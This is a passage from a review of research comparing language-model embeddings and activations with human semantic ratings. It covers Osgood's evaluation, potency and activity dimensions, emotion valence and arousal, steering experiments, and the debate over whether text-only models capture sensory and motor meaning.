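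Two further checks support the method. Projecting words onto only one end of a scale, such as the average of *large*, *big* and *huge*, gave a median correlation of just .06, so the correlation with human ratings depends almost entirely on the contrast between antonyms. Grand and colleagues also removed the items with the most extreme ratings, to test whether the axes could only separate extremes such as whales and mice. In the 32 combinations with significant results, removing ten items lowered the median correlation from .61 to .47, so the axes also ordered the less extreme items to some extent.

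Joseph and Morgan (2020) found a similar unevenness in how word vectors reflect beliefs about kinds of people. On average, the vectors matched survey answers closely across seventeen dimensions, but the match was much closer for gender than for race.

These studies show that word vectors contain many human judgments about single properties. But Osgood's finding was about how scales relate to one another across all kinds of words. Testing whether a model reproduces those relationships requires one list of words that people have rated on many scales.

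### The survey of 360 words

Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston collected such ratings from 1,750 people on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, with quotas to make the sample resemble the US population. They took their 360 words and 20 of their scales from a 1958 study that Osgood's co-author George Suci wrote with James Jenkins and Wallace Russell. They added scales for social qualities, such as free–unfree and equal–unequal. Each person rated only some of the word–scale combinations, and each word received about 24 ratings per scale.

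The 1958 study picked words whose ratings had varied a lot in earlier research. This probably makes the test easier than one on random words, since large differences are easier to reproduce than small ones.

Kozlowski and colleagues started from 40 scales and kept 28. They dropped near-duplicates, such as human–machine, which resembles natural–artificial. This makes a simple structure harder to find, because duplicates would inflate the leading components. They also dropped scales whose ratings varied too much for a reliable average, such as liberal–conservative, and scales with too few usable antonyms, such as deserving–undeserving. Dropping these last two groups, however, makes good correlations more likely. Kozlowski and Boutyline, who count 36 scales in the survey, removed only four near-duplicates and kept 32.

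### Results for token embeddings

Token embeddings are a demanding place to look for human judgments because the model looks them up before it processes anything. Even so, in the Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, projections correlated with human ratings at about .3 to .7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but moderately weaker results. A correlation of .7 corresponds to about half of the variation in the ratings and .3 to less than a tenth, so the models' scores for individual words are far from interchangeable with human ones. However, the axes were not fitted to the ratings, and averages of 24 ratings are noisy, both of which tend to lower the correlations.

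The relations between scales matched better. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the survey's 378 correlations between scales with the three corresponding sets of numbers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| What they measured in the model | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|
| Correlations between projections of the survey words | .82 |
| Correlations between projections of the whole vocabulary | .73 |
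| Cosines between the axes themselves | .76 |

The third result is the most informative because it doesn't depend on the choice of words to project. In a space with thousands of dimensions, all 28 axes could be at right angles to one another. Many pairs of axes were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below .05, but many others had cosines between .1 and .3, and the pairs with larger cosines tended to be scales that people also associate.

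However, evaluation alone could produce much of this match. In a factor model, each factor's contribution to the correlation between two scales is the product of their loadings on that factor. The sum of a factor's squared contributions over all pairs of scales grows with the square of its share of the variation. In Osgood's first analysis, the shares were roughly 34 per cent for evaluation, 8 for potency and 6 for activity, and their squares are 1,156, 64 and 36. Evaluation would account for over 90 per cent of the total. If the new survey is similar, a model that captured the good–bad dimension but not potency or activity could still score well on this comparison.

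Principal component analysis is more informative here because it separates the dimensions. The first three components accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation in the model's projections, compared with about 11 per cent for unrelated scales. The share was larger in the human survey than in any of the Gemma models, so the human ratings are more tightly organised.

### The loss from whitening

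Some researchers regard overlap between axes as a nuisance. For example, if a developer adds a direction to a model's vectors to make its output more polite, and that direction overlaps with one for agreement, the output may also become more agreeable. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch reduce such side effects by whitening the space, which means multiplying each vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. This shrinks the directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction.

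Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, and the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. They conclude that the overlap between the axes carries meaning. People also draw on a general sense of good and bad when they rate something as kind or beautiful, and whitening weakens whatever the axes share.

The correlations may also have fallen because whitening gives every direction the same weight, including directions with little variation that may be mostly noise. This could happen even if the overlap between axes were not meaningful. The result shows that the original space is closer to human ratings than the whitened one, but not which of the two effects is responsible.

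### Results for activations

Token embeddings are only the input to a model, and most attempts to monitor or steer models work on activations in the middle layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore repeated the analysis on activations from Llama 3.2 3B at layer 8, about 30 per cent of the way through the model, and from Llama 3.1 70B at layer 40, halfway through. They chose these layers after preliminary tests showed clear semantic structure there, which may make the results look slightly stronger. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

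The four prompts ask the model to tell the user about the word, give its associations with the word, say what it thinks of on hearing the word, and define the word. For the definition prompt, the researchers also wrote the start of the model's answer ("The word … means"). They averaged the activations over every token in a prompt. In a decoder, tokens that come before the word have the same activations whichever word follows, so they cancel when one antonym's activations are subtracted from the other's. Using only the prompt's last token gave consistent results.

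The correlations with human ratings over all 360 words ranged from above .3 on the weakest scale to above .8 on the strongest. The top of the range is higher than for token embeddings, but the studies used different models and partly different words and scales, so the intermediate layers may not explain the whole difference.

The low-dimensional structure was also more pronounced, with three components accounting for more than 70 per cent of the variation in the words' projections. Kozlowski and Boutyline then analysed the 32 axes directly, without projecting any words, which is a harder test because the choice of words can't create the overlap. Three components accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation among the axes in the small model and more than 33 per cent in the large one, compared with about 9 per cent if the axes were all at right angles to one another.

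Right angles are a weak baseline, though, because language-model vectors often vary much more in some directions than in others, which would tend to make any two axes overlap, whatever they mean. Axes built from random pairs of words would show how much overlap to expect. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues re-examined a prize-winning paper on the geometry of concepts in language models and obtained similar results from random directions. Three components could explain a large share of the variation even among random axes, but random axes would not reproduce which scales people associate with each other, so the match with the survey is better evidence than the share of variation explained.

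### Steering one scale and measuring another

A model could show all of these patterns without using the axes, so both papers use steering experiments to test whether it does use them. They ask the model whether it associates a word more with one antonym or the other, such as *winter* with *kind* or *cruel*, and record the probability of each answer. They then shift the vector for *winter* towards *beautiful* and away from *ugly*, and ask about *kind* and *cruel* again.

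Kozlowski and Boutyline replace the activation *w* with

*w*′ = *w* + α‖*w*‖*f*,

where *f* is the axis scaled to length 1 and α is 0.33, so the shift is a third as long as the activation itself. They apply it in one layer, and only at the two places where the word occurs in the prompt. The answer comes later, so the shift can affect it only by changing what the model has computed about the word.

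The expected size of the side effect follows from the geometry. Suppose that the model's judgment on kind–cruel depends on the word's projection onto a second axis *g*, also of length 1. The steering changes this projection by

*w*′ · *g* − *w* · *g* = α‖*w*‖(*f* · *g*),

and *f* · *g* is the cosine between the two axes. With a cosine of .3, the word moves 0.33‖*w*‖ along the axis that the researchers steer and about 0.1‖*w*‖ along the other. If the cosine is zero, the second judgment shouldn't change at all. Nothing guarantees this outcome in a real model, because all the later layers lie between the shift and the answer, and they could transform the information in any way.

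As predicted, the side effects on other scales rose with the cosine between the axes in both papers, and negative cosines went with effects in the opposite direction. Kozlowski and colleagues steered the token embeddings. In the smallest Gemma model, they found that steering along one axis shifted the answers on the most closely aligned scales by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects in the larger Gemma models were smaller but still substantial.

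Side effects in activations were also much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 3-billion one, but so was the effect of steering on the target scale. The smaller side effects therefore don't show that the scales are more independent in the large model. Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute the difference to the large model's general resistance to steering.

If safe–dangerous, true–false and good–bad share a few dimensions, as Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest they may, developers who steer models would find it easier to monitor these distinctions together but harder to change one without changing the others.

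The steering results are limited as evidence for the full human structure in the same way as the correlations between scales. Many of the scales have a good end and a bad end, so a shift towards *beautiful* may just make the word more positive in general. Removing the evaluative part from every axis and steering with what remains could show whether potency and activity also have effects of their own.

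### Whether potency is there at all

The first component is evaluation in both the survey and the models. In the survey, the bad–good and sick–healthy scales load most strongly on it, with words such as *fraud* and *thief* at one end and *graceful* and *peace* at the other. Bad–good also loads most strongly on the first component in all three Gemma models.

The second component doesn't match nearly as well. In the survey, it loads most on passive–active and slow–fast, which suggests activity, but its extreme words are *lazy* and *soft* at one end and *sword* and *army* at the other. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore interpret it as weakness against power. In the Gemma embeddings, the second component loads most on blank–colourful and bland–savoury, and runs from *plain*, *slow* and *base* to *spicy*, *fiery* and *charming*. They call this "vibrancy" and concede that it is not really potency.

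The third component matches more closely between the survey and the embeddings. In the survey it separates *tornado*, *child* and *puppies* from *plain*, *chair* and *box*, and in the embeddings it separates *rapid* and *danger* from *calm* and *slow*. So the leading dimensions of the embeddings include evaluation and something like activity, but none that is clearly potency.

In activations too, only the first component corresponds closely to its human counterpart. This may be weaker evidence against the view than it seems, because principal component analysis can hardly separate two components that account for similar amounts of variation. A slightly different set of words or antonyms may mix them in new proportions. Osgood's potency and activity factors were of similar size, so the analysis could easily mix their counterparts in a model even if the model contained both.

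For this reason, Kozlowski and Boutyline used canonical correlation analysis to compare the first three components as a group, and found high correlations on all three dimensions. With 32 points, the squared canonical correlations between two unrelated sets of three components would add up to about 0.29 on average. The largest correlation could easily reach .4 or .5 by chance, but three high ones would be very unlikely. The activations therefore seem to contain something close to the human three-dimensional space, even though their second and third axes point in different directions from the human ones.

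Human ratings don't determine where those axes should point either. Dodds and colleagues (2023) describe the essential meaning of words as a plane, like a compass, whose main axes run from powerful to weak and from dangerous to safe. Any two directions in a plane that aren't parallel can serve as its coordinates, so evaluation, potency and activity are partly a convention for describing the human data. Evaluation is less arbitrary than the other two because it accounts for so much more of the variation that it is hard to confuse with another direction.

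### Components found without antonyms

One worry about the Kozlowski papers is that researchers picked the antonyms. Studies of emotion avoid this by starting with vectors for many emotions and deriving the components from them. If human emotions differ mainly in valence and arousal, the first two components should correspond to those two dimensions.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* does this for a Gemma model that was not trained as a chatbot.

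In this 2026 study, the first component of 171 emotion vectors correlated at .72 with human ratings of pleasure, and the second at .67 with human ratings of arousal, over the 45 emotions that had ratings. Each component correlated only weakly with the other rating. But when the analysis used only those 45 emotions, the second component no longer corresponded to arousal, so even in this study the second dimension depends on which emotions are included.

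The same contrast appears in models that process images as well as text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares 21 sets of emotion vectors with two sets of human ratings. For valence, 14 of the vector sets correlated above .8 with at least one set of ratings, but for arousal only four did. Each correlation uses just six emotions, so one that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The 14 valence results are too many to attribute to chance, but the four arousal results are less convincing evidence.

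*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) interprets the second component in Llama 3.1 8B as dominance or a sense of control, rather than arousal or vibrancy, and adds that the match with psychologists' dimensions is not exact. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found arousal spread over the lesser components, which may explain why it is hard to find in any one of them. In that paper, ridge regression on several components together recovered valence at .97 and arousal at .87. These figures measure agreement with the model's own emotion ratings, so they don't show that the model resembles people, but they do suggest that a dimension can be present without having its own component.

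### The choice of antonyms

The antonyms can also create overlap between scales directly. Suppose that the lists for soft–hard and kind–cruel both contained *gentle* and *harsh*. If the ten differences in each list were otherwise unrelated, this shared pair would give the two axes a cosine of .1, which is at the lower end of the overlaps that Kozlowski and colleagues describe as substantial. Pairs that are only close in meaning would have a similar but smaller effect. Softness and kindness share vocabulary because people associate them, so this overlap is not purely an error, but some of it comes from the lists.

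Some of the rated words were probably also used to build the axes. *Calm* and *slow* are among the survey's words, and they also name ends of the scales excited–calm and fast–slow. Even if all the antonyms' vectors were unrelated and of equal length, each antonym would have a cosine of about .22 with its own axis, because it is part of the average. People rate *slow* as slow, so each such word raises the correlation a little. With at most 20 antonyms per scale and 301 or 360 rated words, this overlap can't explain correlations of .7 or .8, but leaving these words out would be an easy improvement.

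Grand and colleagues defend choosing antonyms by arguing that any test of word vectors requires choosing words, and that projection, unlike regression, does not use the human ratings. The defence is reasonable as long as researchers choose the pairs before they know the scores. They can also check the pairs without ratings by using Boutyline and Johnston's PairDir score, which measures how nearly parallel the differences between the antonyms' vectors are. *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a programming tutorial, applies PairDir to randomly assembled pairs such as *tranquil*–*dense*, and the best of them scores only about .06.

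Neu, Dillon and Erk compute each axis from human ratings instead of antonyms. This removes the researcher's choice of words but gives up the main advantage of projection, because an axis built from ratings, like a regression probe, must be tested on words or tasks not used to build it. They used their axes to predict which of two grammatical patterns intransitive verbs follow, and the axes for movement and for being alive predicted this better than others they tried.

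### Emotions and personality traits on the same axes

*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) also builds axes from ratings, and uses them to map constructs that psychologists usually measure separately. Its vectors come from GloVe, so the study shows how much of the structure is available from word co-occurrence alone, but it isn't evidence about language models themselves.

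Plisiecki fitted the axes to the valence, arousal and dominance ratings from Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert. The fit was best for valence (.73), followed by dominance (.67) and arousal (.58). The high end of the arousal axis has words like *rage*, *frenzy* and *murder*, and the low end has *shelf*, *drawer* and *meadow*. The high end of the dominance axis has many words like *wonderful*, *fantastic* and *exceptional*, which express praise more than power.

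Plisiecki then placed 27 emotions on these axes, using about 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled for emotion. He computed a direction for each emotion from the words in the comments and took its cosine with each axis. Love, excitement and joy were the most positive, and annoyance and embarrassment the most negative. Fear, anger and nervousness had the highest arousal. Dominance added almost no information beyond valence, since the two correlated at .96 across the emotions. After Plisiecki subtracted the part of dominance that valence predicts, anger, annoyance and disgust scored slightly higher on it than fear and nervousness did, as one would expect.

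Personality traits were harder to place. For each of the "Big Five" traits, Plisiecki had only the wording of 60 questionnaire items and each item's correlation with the trait among some 307,000 people. Conscientiousness came out positive, calm and high in dominance, neuroticism negative and tense, and extraversion highest in arousal. These positions look sensible, but the fits behind them are weaker than they appear. The correlation for conscientiousness was .72, but a regression with 20 predictors and 60 items would reach about .58 on pure noise. The result for agreeableness was not significant. The direction for openness ran from pleasure and food at one end to politics and legislation at the other, apparently because some of the openness items ask about liberal views.

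## The view that text alone leaves out sensory and motor meaning

Models match people best on evaluation, or how good or bad something is, which people write about often. People write much less about smells or leg movements. Many researchers also believe that people build word meanings partly from perceiving and acting, which a model trained only on text has never done. If they are right, models should match people less well on ratings of sensory experience and bodily action.

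### The grounded-cognition argument

*Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes grounded cognition as a research programme that studies how concepts gain meaning through modalities such as sight and movement. According to *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* (Fernandino and Conant, 2023), the programme's central claim is that understanding a word reactivates traces of experience associated with it, in brain networks that overlap with those for perceiving and acting. Understanding *lemon* would then involve some of the same brain activity as tasting a lemon.

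Supporters argue that words can't get their meaning from other words alone. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one unknown word to the next without finding out what any of them referred to. This is the symbol-grounding problem, and Fernandino and Conant think it applies equally to a system that learns only which words occur together. *Language writ large* extends the argument to chatbots, which it describes as completely lacking the sensorimotor grounding that lets people connect words with things.

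On a milder version of this view, people ground some words directly in experience and others through their links to those words. A person who knows horses and stripes from experience can learn the word *zebra* from a sentence. Text can therefore teach people a lot about how things look and feel, but a text-only model has no directly grounded words to start from.

Critics reply that people blind from birth make judgments about colour that resemble those of sighted people. They also suggest that activity in the brain's sensory areas during reading may be a by-product, which spreads there after the reader has understood the word.

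Ratings can test the claim that text carries less of the information behind sensory and motor ratings than of the information behind other ratings. They can't settle the stronger claim that a model's words don't refer to anything, because a system could learn from text how people rate smells without connecting the word *smell* to any smell. For the two main norms, *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) predicts that models will agree with people less on the Lancaster senses than on the Glasgow scales. A second prediction is that models also trained on images should improve most on visual scales.

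A difference between models and people on these scales would also matter for theories of the mind. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that if grounded and ungrounded representations were the same, there would be little reason to think grounding matters. If they differ, at most one can be the better model of the mind, and data from people should show which.

### Ratings from four language models

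*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for this view. The researchers compared human ratings with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used seven Glasgow scales, which they call non-sensorimotor (valence, arousal, dominance, size, gender association, concreteness and imageability), and all eleven Lancaster scales, six sensory and five motor. The sensory and motor comparisons cover the 4,442 words in both sets of norms, and the others cover all 5,553 Glasgow words.

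Xu and colleagues gave each model the same instructions as the human raters, followed by a list of words, and had it rate the whole list on one scale at a time. They ran each model four times and averaged the results. When they used the Lancaster question to ask to what extent the model experienced a word by smelling, they got the reply that it had no body, so they asked to what extent "human beings" experience it instead. They then made the same change for the Glasgow scales.

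Another difference is that human raters saw pictures of body parts in the motor task. GPT-3.5 and PaLM couldn't process the pictures, so all four models got a description in words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* leaves out the motor scales for this reason. PaLM also returned sensory ratings for only 2,474 of the 4,442 words.

All of these are prompted ratings, not activations, so a low score may mean that a model lacks the information, or that the information is in its activations but doesn't reach its answer. The OpenAI ratings date from May and June 2023, and all four models are several generations behind current ones.

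### Agreement on single scales

Xu and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between each model's average ratings and the average human ratings. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had already reported some of the OpenAI results in a preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*. The table combines figures from both versions.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | .90 | .93 |
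| Arousal | .64 | .64 |
| Dominance | .62 | .63 |
| Concreteness | .71 | .93 |
| Imageability | .26 | .91 |
| Sight | .27 | .76 |
| Foot and leg | .38 | .58 |

In the preprint, the median correlation for GPT-4 was .77 on the non-sensorimotor scales and .57 on the sensory and motor ones. For GPT-3.5 the medians were .64 and .35.

The published paper tests the difference with the Mann–Whitney *U*. Pairing each of the 7 non-sensorimotor scales with each of the 11 sensorimotor scales gives 77 comparisons, and *U* is the number in which the non-sensorimotor scale has the higher correlation. It was 65 for GPT-4, 67 for GPT-3.5, 76 for PaLM and 77 for Gemini. The two groups therefore barely overlap for the Google models but overlap more for GPT-4, whose correlations for touch (.76) and for hand and arm (.66) are higher than those for arousal and dominance.

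The high scores for valence are hard to reconcile with the stronger forms of grounded cognition. Xu and colleagues call valence non-sensorimotor because the rating question doesn't mention a sense or a body part, but they add that such scales may still involve the body. Fernandino and Conant count feelings as experience, along with perception and action. By their definition, GPT-3.5 reproduced the ratings of one kind of experience almost perfectly from text.

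### Agreement with individual raters

People also disagree more about some scales than others, so Xu and colleagues used agreement between individuals as a benchmark. For each scale, they correlated ratings between pairs of people, and between each person and each run of a model. They then counted how often the model–human correlations were not significantly lower than the human–human ones.

| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini | Total |
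|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The totals fall steeply, but GPT-4 had all six of the sensory and motor successes. Its ratings for sight, touch, taste and interoception agreed with a person's about as well as another person's did. Its clearest failure was hearing, where its average agreement was 1.11 standard deviations below the human benchmark, compared with 0.30 for smell. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini were at least 2.2 standard deviations below the benchmark for smell and at least 2.7 below it for taste.

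Xu and colleagues had 22,730 pairs of people for each Glasgow scale, but only 105 for each Lancaster sensory scale and 196 for each Lancaster motor scale. A significant difference is harder to find with less data. Having fewer pairs should therefore have made it easier for models to pass on the sensory and motor scales, so it can't explain why most models failed.

Passing is fairly easy, though, because two people's ratings both contain personal quirks and mistakes, while a model's ratings may be closer to an average over many people. On valence, all four models' ratings matched individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings matched one another.

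### Similarity analysis by domain

Xu and colleagues also ran RSA on the standardised ratings, using Euclidean distances and treating the non-sensorimotor, sensory and motor scales separately. The mean correlations between each model's RDM and those of individual raters were:

| Scales | The two OpenAI models | The two Google models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | .36 and .45 | .27 and .35 |
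| Sensory | .33 and .45 | .01 and .14 |
| Motor | .13 and .25 | .03 and .14 |

The higher figure in each OpenAI pair is presumably GPT-4's, since it also did better on the single scales.

Xu and colleagues summarise their results as a decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor scales, but the RSA means fit this description only loosely. For the OpenAI models, the means for the sensory scales were just .01 to .03 below those for the non-sensorimotor scales, and only the motor scales were much lower. For the Google models, the large drop came between the non-sensorimotor and sensory scales, and the motor scales were no worse than the sensory ones. The OpenAI results therefore suggest difficulty mainly with motor meaning, while the Google results suggest difficulty with both sensory and motor meaning.

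Noise in a single person's ratings lowers all of these correlations, possibly by different amounts for different groups of scales. The table therefore can't show how much of the weak motor result is due to the models.

### Concreteness and other norms

The gap might come from concrete words such as *hammer*, which could depend more on the senses than abstract words such as *justice* do. Xu and colleagues checked this by removing the part of each model–human correlation that concreteness could explain. The adjusted correlations closely followed the original ones across scales and models (.93), so scales with poor agreement still had poor agreement.

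They also sorted the words by concreteness, divided them into groups of 100 and computed the correlations within each group. They found no overall effect of concreteness, though agreement on the sensory scales may have been better for concrete words. The preprint gives a similar result for all scales together, with a median correlation for GPT-4 of .65 on concrete words and .56 on abstract ones. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions, in connection with the study, the idea that a lack of grounding limits models most on concrete words. These results don't fit that idea well. However, abstract words probably differ less from one another in their sensory ratings, which would lower their correlations however well the model captured their meanings.

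Xu and colleagues then had the models rate words from other norms to see whether the results depended on particular questions. GPT-4's correlation for valence fell only slightly, from .93 to .88, but some other correlations fell further. GPT-4's correlation for arousal fell from .64 to .43, Gemini's from .66 to .15, and PaLM's correlation for valence from .78 to .44.

This check covered only scales on which a model had already correlated above .6 with people, so it can't show whether the low scores were due to the wording. However, for touch and for hand and arm, the nearest alternative was a norm about grasping, on which GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ones at .88. This is well above its .66 for hand and arm, although grasping is just as bodily. Some of GPT-4's shortfall on the Lancaster scale may therefore come from the question or the words chosen for rating.

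### Whether images explain GPT-4's improvement

OpenAI trained GPT-4 and Google trained Gemini on images as well as text, while their earlier models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if training on images helped, the newer models should have improved most on scales related to sight.

They first measured how closely each scale is related to sight in the human ratings, ignoring the sign of the correlation. It was .69 for imageability and .62 for concreteness, but only .01 for taste and .02 for torso. Next, they measured the improvement on each scale as

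*z*(*r*₂) − *z*(*r*₁), where *z*(*r*) = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)].

Here *r*₁ is the text-only model's correlation with people and *r*₂ is the newer model's. The formula, known as Fisher's transformation, gives more weight to a gain near the top of the range. GPT-4's improvement was 1.26 for imageability, 0.72 for sight and 0.19 for valence.

Across the 18 scales, a scale's relation to sight explained 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26 per cent of that in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The preprint also repeated the analysis with other scales in place of sight, and the pattern was weaker the less the replacement scale had to do with sight.

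Xu and colleagues conclude that images were a major factor in GPT-4's improvement, but the 70 per cent figure describes differences in improvement between scales, not the share of the improvement that images caused. If better training on text had raised all 18 scales by the same amount, that gain would not affect the figure.

A more basic problem is that each company contributes only one pair of models. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that little is publicly known about how GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 apart from the images. A larger model, more text or better training in following instructions could also have helped more on some scales than on others. Using 18 scales doesn't solve this, because each comparison involves the same two models.

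Imageability, where the improvement was largest, shows how misleading the comparison can be. Human ratings of imageability and concreteness correlate at .91 in the Glasgow norms, and GPT-3.5's concreteness ratings correlated with human ones at .71. If GPT-3.5 had repeated its concreteness ratings when asked about imageability, they would probably have correlated with human imageability ratings at about .65 (.71 × .91) instead of .26. So GPT-3.5 already had much of the information it needed, without any images, but did not use it in its answers. Much of GPT-4's improvement on this scale may therefore come from handling the question better.

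Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model, performs about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further evidence that models still have trouble with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 processes only text, so if it also matches GPT-4 on the visual scales, a model can reach that level without images.

### Why text might fall short

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the low motor scores. People may rarely put movements into words, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does. They support the second explanation by citing evidence that damage to the brain's motor areas makes it harder for people to process action words.

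If sensory and motor information is merely rare in text, later models should gradually close the gap as they learn more from the same text or train on more of it. If text doesn't contain the information, the gap should remain. Xu and colleagues accept that language alone might eventually supply this kind of knowledge, but call it an inefficient way to learn, since models train on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime.

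Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, read the study as evidence that language alone gives an impoverished picture of highly embodied concepts. They also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. It appears to contain quite a lot, since *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* reports that a regression on text-based vectors predicts sensorimotor ratings at .62 on average. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, also find that further training on human ratings brings a model closer to people.

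Hollander (2025), in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, agrees with Xu and colleagues that models struggle with the Lancaster scales when prompted for ratings without such training.

### Word priming and brain activity

Measurements other than ratings also support the grounded view. If people store meanings as experience, ratings of experience should predict how they process words, and predict it better than vectors learned from text do.

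Fernandino and Conant tested this with priming, the effect in which people recognise a word faster just after a related one. Thirty-one people saw a word for 150 milliseconds, then a row of hash marks, and then a string of letters. They had to decide as fast as possible whether the string was a real word. Each of 210 target nouns appeared in two sessions, each time after a different word. The priming effect was the difference between a person's two response times for the same target, after adjusting for how fast the person was in each session. A model of meaning predicts this difference from

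similarity(target, prime B) − similarity(target, prime A).

Fernandino and Conant compared ten such models. One, Exp48, used 48 of the attributes that Binder and colleagues had people rate, and another used nine of the eleven Lancaster scales. Five were text-based vectors, including GloVe and word2vec, an older method that learns to predict words from their neighbours. The other three relied on categories, such as animals and tools.

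All ten models predicted priming, and Exp48 did best, with a correlation of .52 when the priming effects were averaged over people. The models' predictions overlapped a lot, so Fernandino and Conant also tested what each one added to the others. Exp48 still predicted priming after they removed what any other model could predict. After they removed what Exp48 could predict, none of the text-based or category models had a significant effect. The nine Lancaster scales also predicted priming beyond all five sets of text-based vectors together. The Lancaster result is useful because Exp48 also includes emotional and causal attributes, while the Lancaster scales cover only the senses and the body.

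Human ratings may predict human behaviour better simply because both come from people. To test this, Fernandino and Conant built a control model from 12 other rated attributes, such as familiarity and complexity, that don't correspond clearly to separate brain systems. It predicted priming less well than the nine Lancaster scales did, so the choice of attributes matters. The differences were small, however. After accounting for GloVe and the best category model, Exp48's average correlation with an individual's priming effects was only .043.

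Fernandino, Tong and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *Decoding the Information Structure Underlying the Neural Representation of Concepts*, using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In one experiment, 36 people saw 320 nouns for objects and events and rated how often they encountered each thing. The researchers then used RSA to compare the models of meaning with the patterns of brain activity.

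Exp48 accounted for everything that word2vec or GloVe could explain in these patterns, plus a further 17 per cent of the explainable variation. It did better in most of the brain areas examined, which combine information from several senses. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories* reports more mixed results. For words about objects, only models that included experience matched activity in two of the areas studied. For words about actions, text-based vectors also matched brain activity, which is surprising if text leaves out movement.

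People's similarity judgments also fit the grounded view. Wingfield and Connell (2022) found that distances in the Lancaster ratings explain part of these judgments that other measures do not.

### Tests with newer models

Word2vec and GloVe are far weaker than current language models. Fernandino and Conant concede that a different text-based model might explain something that Exp48 doesn't. In *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) tested this with BERT and several related models, using the same 320 nouns and brain scans.

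Without any fitted regression, BERT's RDM correlated at .53 with the RDM from Exp48, so BERT's activations reflect a good deal of the structure in the experiential ratings. BERT's correlation with the brain data was .23, compared with .27 for Exp48. Bavaresco and Fernández averaged the three layers that matched each data set best, which probably inflates BERT's correlations a little.

To remove what Exp48 could explain, they then fitted *ŷ* = *a* + *bx*, where *y* is a distance in the BERT RDM and *x* is the corresponding distance in the Exp48 RDM. They correlated the remainder, *y* − *ŷ*, with the distances in the brain data. Word2vec and GloVe had explained no brain activity beyond what Exp48 explained, but the text-only models in this test did. The claim that experiential ratings cover everything useful in text-based vectors therefore doesn't extend even to BERT, which dates from 2018.

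In the same study, Bavaresco and Fernández compared two BERT-based models trained further on the same million Wikipedia sentences, one of which also learned from 83,000 captioned images. This isolates the effect of images better than comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The text-only model matched both Exp48 (.52 against .45) and the brain data better. The advantage shrank for more concrete words but didn't disappear. These are small models with a particular kind of training, so images may still help others, but adding images doesn't guarantee a more human-like arrangement of words.

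In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) scanned eight healthy adults and six people with language impairments after a stroke while they thought about the features of 57 pictured things. Exp48 again matched brain activity best in both groups, but the text-based models it was compared with were still word2vec and GloVe. Nobody appears to have repeated the priming or brain comparisons with a current large language model.

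## The view that sensory and motor ratings can be read from activations

Xu and colleagues asked models for ratings, but the answers don't establish what the models' vectors contain. Other researchers fit regression probes to the vectors instead. These probes predict ratings of taste, touch and movement fairly well, even from vectors learned from text alone.

### Traces of experience in text

People write about what they see, smell and do, so *garlic* tends to appear near *aroma* and *breath*, and *football* near *kick*. A system that learns from such patterns will tend to give *garlic* a vector similar to those of other smelly things. If the vectors for smelly and odourless things differ along a consistent direction, a regression fitted to the smell ratings of some words should predict the smell ratings of others. The system doesn't need a sense of smell for this, because the text it learns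 from reflects what its writers smelled.

Max Louwerse proposed a version of this idea, the Symbol Interdependency Hypothesis, in 2008. *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021) connects it with the finding that language repeats much of what people learn through their senses.

The argument is only that text contains the information a reader would need to guess how strongly garlic smells, which is compatible with people learning what *garlic* means by smelling it. If this is right, regressions on activations should predict ratings for new words better than chance, and should not do much worse on sensory scales than on others. Even then, a regression might succeed by using a property that correlates with smell, such as being food, which is why researchers later used control experiments to question such probes.

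### Early regressions on the Binder attributes

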